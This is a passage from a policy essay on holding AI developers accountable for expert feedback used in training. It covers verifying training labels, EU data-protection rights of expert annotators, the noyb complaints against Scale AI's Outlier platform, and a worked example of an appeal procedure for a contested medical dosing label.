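The auditor would then know that the scores were genuine, but she would still need evidence that the developer used them to train the chatbot. Liu and Sharma record each step as it happens, so their method might extend to training on these scores, though they tested it only on ordinary language-model training. *VRMaaS* doesn't cover training the chatbot on the scores either.

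The developer must also release the model it trained. It could publish a hash of the trained weights and run the chatbot in an enclave that certifies those weights with each answer, as the Cambridge prototype did for a small model. If the developer later retrained the chatbot to be more polite, the weights and their hash would change. The auditor would then need evidence about the additional training, even if the cardiologists' labels had stayed the same.

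## Who can contest a judgment, and by what procedure

Even if a developer proves that it trained the released model on exactly the labels the cardiologists' votes produced, one of those labels could still be medically wrong. Anyone who thinks a label is wrong needs a way to contest it. The challenger might be an expert whose judgment the developer overruled or misused, a user harmed by the model's advice, or a profession that thinks the standard itself is wrong.

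### Who has a claim

Suppose cardiologist 4 marked answer 37 unsafe, but the final label is "safe". She has little ground to object if she lost the vote, or if the experts were only standing in for the designers, the role that Coyne calls extension. She has a stronger claim if the vendor recorded her mark wrongly, or if the developer dropped it for a false reason or used her work for a purpose she never agreed to. To find out, she needs her own marks as the vendor stored them, the final labels, the reason for any exclusion, and an account of how the marks were used.

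A patient who took a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice has more at stake and less information. She has her conversation with the chatbot, but she can't show that any cardiologist's feedback caused the answer, and a procedure that required such proof would reject every user. A fairer procedure would ask her to show that the model still gives the wrong answer, and require the developer to look for the cause. The developer would then need to show her what it found and what it changed. A court would decide compensation separately, and would also consider which version of the model she used and what the developer knew about the fault.

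A society of kidney specialists might object to an instruction that defines "safe" as safe for a typical adult. One such instruction can affect dozens of labels, so this kind of challenge could do the most good. The society would need to see the instructions, the rubric, the medical guideline behind them and how the votes split, but no names. But it has the weakest legal right to see any of this, because none of it is information about the society's members, and the documentation that the EU's AI Act requires goes to authorities.

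### An accountant's exam and a bank's shareholders

The expert has the clearest legal rights of the three, at least in Europe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of their personal data and to the correction of errors in it. A cardiologist can use these rights only if her opinion of a drug dose counts as information about her. The EU's Court of Justice has decided two cases that bear on this.

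The first case concerned Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who failed the same exam four times. After challenging his result without success, he asked the accountancy institute for all the personal data it held about him. It sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script. In 2017, applying the law that the GDPR later replaced, the Court ruled that his answers were his personal data because they reflected his knowledge and reasoning. The examiner's comments were his personal data too, because they gave an opinion of his performance. The Court added that the comments were also information about the examiner.

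Under the ruling, Nowak could ask the institute to correct its records if, for instance, it had mixed up two candidates' scripts, but he couldn't replace his wrong answers with right ones. He also had no right to the exam questions, because they were not information about him.

A cardiologist who judges the model's answers is in the examiner's position, so her comments are information about her. When the vendor's checkers assess her work, she is in the candidate's position, and she could probably obtain the note that led the developer to drop her as careless. If the vendor had stored her "unsafe" as "safe", she could have it corrected, but she couldn't use this right to change a mark she had come to regret. She has no general right to the 100 model answers, because they resemble the exam questions. However, a list of marks means little without the answers, and in 2023 the Court held that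 people can get extracts from documents if they need them to understand their own data.

The second case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), involved an arrangement much like the identity file. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had taken over Banco Popular in 2017 and arranged its sale. It then invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had valued the bank. Each comment had a random 33-digit code, and only the Board could link a code to a name. The Board had created the codes for audits, so that it could prove in court that it had considered every comment. Some commenters complained that the Board had never told them Deloitte would read their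 comments.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), reports three findings. A personal opinion expresses its author's thinking and is therefore closely linked to that author, whatever its subject. Data under a pseudonym may be personal data for one organisation but not for another that can't identify the people concerned. An organisation that collects data must judge its duty to inform people from its own position at the time of collection, so the Board had to tell people about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not have identified anyone. The Court sent the case back to the lower court. The case concerned a regulation that covers only EU institutions, but EU law generally requires courts to read matching rules in the GDPR the same way.

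*The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (Chiara, 2025) describes the result as a relative approach to data protection, under which whether the cardiologists' marks are personal data depends on who holds them. They are personal data for the keeper of the identity file and for a vendor that pays each cardiologist by name. They may not be for a developer that sees only pseudonyms, and a cardiologist would then have to send her request to the vendor. But with only nine people on the panel, the developer may be able to recognise her from her specialty, her working hours and the way she writes her reasons, which would make the marks personal data for the developer too.

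The vendor should in any case tell the cardiologists before they start that a developer and perhaps an auditor will receive their marks. Saying "an AI developer" may be enough, because the GDPR lets a company name categories of recipients at that stage. The Court held in 2023, in a case against Austria's postal service, that someone who later makes an access request can normally learn the recipients' actual names. A European who, like Katya, didn't know whose model she was training could make such a request. The vendor might reply that its client's name is a trade secret, and a regulator or court would have to weigh that against her right of access.

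### What one person's data leaves out

An access request covers only the data of the person who makes it. Cardiologist 4 could obtain her own 100 marks, but they would not show her that the developer had dropped two colleagues or that three labels had changed as a result. Even if all nine cardiologists made requests and pooled the results, they would have all 900 marks but not the voting rule or the list of models trained on the labels.

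A request sent to the developer may produce little. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes the case of a person in the Netherlands who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for any personal data it had used in training. OpenAI replied that its training data does not link information to particular identities and has no index of people. It said it could search for something specific, such as an email address, but that this would not find every mention of a person. It searched for this person's email address, found nothing, and promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training. The regulator closed the file in May 2025, almost two years after the request.

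That exchange was about a member of the public and text from the internet. A vendor couldn't easily give the same answer, because it has to know which expert did which work to pay for it. But OpenAI's answer could be true of expert feedback too once the developer has merged the cardiologists' marks into 100 labels and mixed those with other training data.

### The complaints against Scale AI

Experts can also struggle to get an answer at all. On October 27, 2026, the Vienna privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over Outlier, the company's platform for AI-training work (*AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, 2026). Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. noyb says more than 900,000 freelancers work for Outlier, but each complaint is about one person.

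The complaints object to advertising trackers on workers' devices, repeated face scans and unanswered access requests. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports noyb's claim that four contributors asked for their data and heard nothing. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to respond. Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said that it discloses its practices and requires consent for them, according to *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (EconoTimes, 2026). The reported parts of its reply explain the identity checks and monitoring but do not mention the four requests.

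No regulator had ruled by early November, and noyb gave no date for a decision. Scale AI has no main office in the EU, so no single authority leads the case (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). The four regulators could therefore reach different conclusions.

Delay matters because evidence can be deleted in the meantime. Popular AI describes an Outlier notice about projects that capture images of workers' screens roughly once a minute. Automated checks of these images can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, and in severe cases a single image is enough. Outlier normally deletes the images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. If it suspended a cardiologist because one image seemed to show a chatbot, the other images from that hour, which might have cleared her, could be deleted weeks before the company had to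 answer her request.

Europeans have a right to contest suspensions like this one. The GDPR lets people demand human review of important decisions that a machine made alone. Member states had to put a newer EU directive on platform work into national law by December 2, 2026. It adds a right to written reasons when a platform suspends a worker's account, and to a reply within two weeks when the worker asks for a review. These rights could get cardiologist 4 her account back, but they would not change the label on answer 37.

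### Appeals against peer reviewers

The nearest models for a procedure that reopens the judgment itself are in peer review. Under a 2011 notice from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), an applicant can appeal a review on four grounds: a reviewer was biased, a reviewer had a conflict of interest, the panel lacked the right expertise, or a reviewer made a factual error that could have substantially changed the outcome. NIH does not accept appeals based only on a difference of scientific opinion. If its staff agree that an appeal has merit, reviewers assess the unchanged application again. Otherwise an advisory council decides, and the applicant can't appeal further.

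An applicant rejected by the National Science Foundation can ask a senior official to consider whether the review was fair and reasonable, in both substance and procedure, but does not get a hearing.

NIH's four grounds for appeal would suit many challenges to expert feedback. For example, a challenger could allege a factual error if a dose was labeled safe but the prescribing information halves it for patients on dialysis. But a challenger who would accept a few more strokes to avoid a serious bleed has a difference of opinion, which a second panel would have no more authority to settle than the first.

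NIH has practical reasons to exclude differences of opinion as grounds for appeal. Most rejected applicants think the reviewers misjudged them, and they can revise the proposal and apply again. The kidney specialists have no similar way to try again, and if the instructions define "safe" badly, the model may repeat the mistake in thousands of answers. A developer should therefore have a separate process for objections to the standard. It could publish the definition, invite comments before each revision, and explain in writing why it accepted or rejected the main ones.

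### A challenge to answer 37

In this invented case, a kidney specialist notices in June that the model recommends the ordinary adult dose of a heart drug for a patient on dialysis. The drug's prescribing information says to halve that dose for such patients. She asks about them 20 times in different words, and the model recommends the full dose 14 times. She can challenge this without knowing that answer 37 exists. She files the model's answers and the prescribing information, and discloses that she has taken lecture fees from the maker of a competing drug.

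An officer who works for the appointed auditor, not the developer, decides whether to accept the challenge. The challenge alleges a factual error that could harm patients, so he accepts it and asks the developer for any labels on similar answers. One of those answers, number 37, recommends the ordinary dose for someone with failing kidneys. The cardiologists had voted six to three that it was safe.

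Two weeks later, the officer sends the specialist answer 37, the relevant instructions and a summary of the cardiologists' reasons. Most of the cardiologists in the majority thought the dose was correct for a typical adult. Five of the six had judged the answer before March 14, when the developer changed the instructions to cover patients with failing kidneys. The officer paraphrases the reasons because a colleague might recognise a cardiologist's phrasing. He also leaves out the pseudonyms so nobody can link one cardiologist's votes across several challenges.

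The officer then recruits three new cardiologists and two kidney specialists, none of whom has worked with the challenger. They judge answer 37 along with 19 others, without knowing which one is under challenge, since knowing might make them more suspicious of it. A majority decides. If each of the five is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the panel will uphold 94% of justified challenges and 6% of unjustified ones. If four votes were required, it would uphold under 1% of unjustified challenges but only 74% of justified ones. Where a wrong dose could seriously injure someone, the simple majority seems the better rule.

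Four of the five panel members mark answer 37 unsafe, and the developer changes the label, keeping the old one on file with its date. The same flaw in the instructions probably affected other answers, so the panel also judges 11 more about drugs whose dose depends on the kidneys, and the developer changes three of those labels. Four corrected labels may be too few to alter the model's behaviour, so the developer adds new examples about kidney disease and retrains the model. The officer repeats the specialist's 20 questions, then asks about patients with healthy kidneys to check that the model hasn't started recommending doses that are too low for them.

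The officer publishes the outcome in a log that the developer can't edit.

| Entry | What the public can read |
|---|---|
| Filed | June 3, by a kidney specialist who has taken fees from a competing drug's maker |
| Ground | Factual error about the dose for patients on dialysis |
| Original label | Safe, by six votes to three |
| Cause | Until March 14, the instructions did not cover patients with failing kidneys |
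| New panel | Unsafe, by four votes to one |
| Correction | Four labels changed; model retrained in July |
| Retest | Wrong dose in 1 of 20 answers, down from 14 |
| Still open | The developer will report on the remaining error by September |

An expert on the original panel could use the same procedure. She would file through the keeper of the identity file to hide her name from the vendor, which might stop giving her work if it knew she had complained. If the developer refused to make a correction, the log would include its reasons, and a regulator or a patient's lawyer could read them.

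### Cost, lobbying and strategic challenges

A leading AI developer can easily afford this procedure. If five experts each work two hours at $200 an hour, a challenge costs $2,000, so 100 challenges a year would cost $200,000 plus the officer's salary. Retraining a model costs far more, but developers retrain their models regularly and could usually save corrections for the next round, warning users in the meantime if a case is urgent.

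The number of complaints might be a bigger problem than the cost of each one. A popular chatbot could attract tens of thousands, many of them from organised campaigns. The Single Resolution Board received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people. Its software identified 20,101 comments, or 84%, as identical to others, and further sorting left 3,730 individual comments to consider. A developer could group complaints in the same way, but it should record how many people made each one. Deloitte received only one copy of each duplicated comment and couldn't tell whether one person or hundreds had made it. The number of people who report a wrong dose doesn't prove that the dose is wrong, but it helps the officer decide what to check first.

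Lobbying is harder to deal with. A drug company could pay specialists to challenge every answer that favours a cheaper competing drug, and a lawyers' association could challenge any answer that makes people less likely to hire a lawyer. Challengers would have to disclose their funding, and they could supply evidence but not vote. These rules would work better against the drug company than against the lawyers' association, because the new panel would consist of lawyers who share the association's interest. For questions such as when to send someone to a professional, the panel should include people who would have to pay for one.

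Someone could also keep filing the same bad challenge until a panel happened to agree. If each attempt had a 6% chance of success, 20 attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. The officer should therefore reopen a decision only for new evidence. A rival developer might file challenges to learn the instructions piece by piece. Limiting the number of challenges per filer would slow this down, but a rival could use several names, so the developer would have to accept some leakage. In virology, where disclosing the reasons can be dangerous, the challenger should learn only the outcome, and a cleared specialist should check the reasoning.

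EU lawmakers have been debating a European Commission proposal to let companies refuse abusive access requests. A speaker quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* considered this one of the more practical parts of a package to simplify the rules. The proposal defines abuse as including use of the right for purposes other than protecting one's data, so a vendor might refuse a cardiologist who wanted her marks to dispute her removal from a panel. Under current law her purpose doesn't matter, since the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a patient could get dental records to prepare a claim against the dentist.

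The available figures suggest that companies leave many legitimate requests without a proper answer. noyb's *Digital Omnibus reality check* examined 121 access requests connected with the group's own cases since 2018 and found that companies had not properly answered 83.5% of them. People usually come to noyb because something has gone wrong, so the rate for all requests is probably lower. But a cardiologist who asks why a vendor dropped her is also in a dispute, so noyb's sample is more relevant to her than to the average customer.
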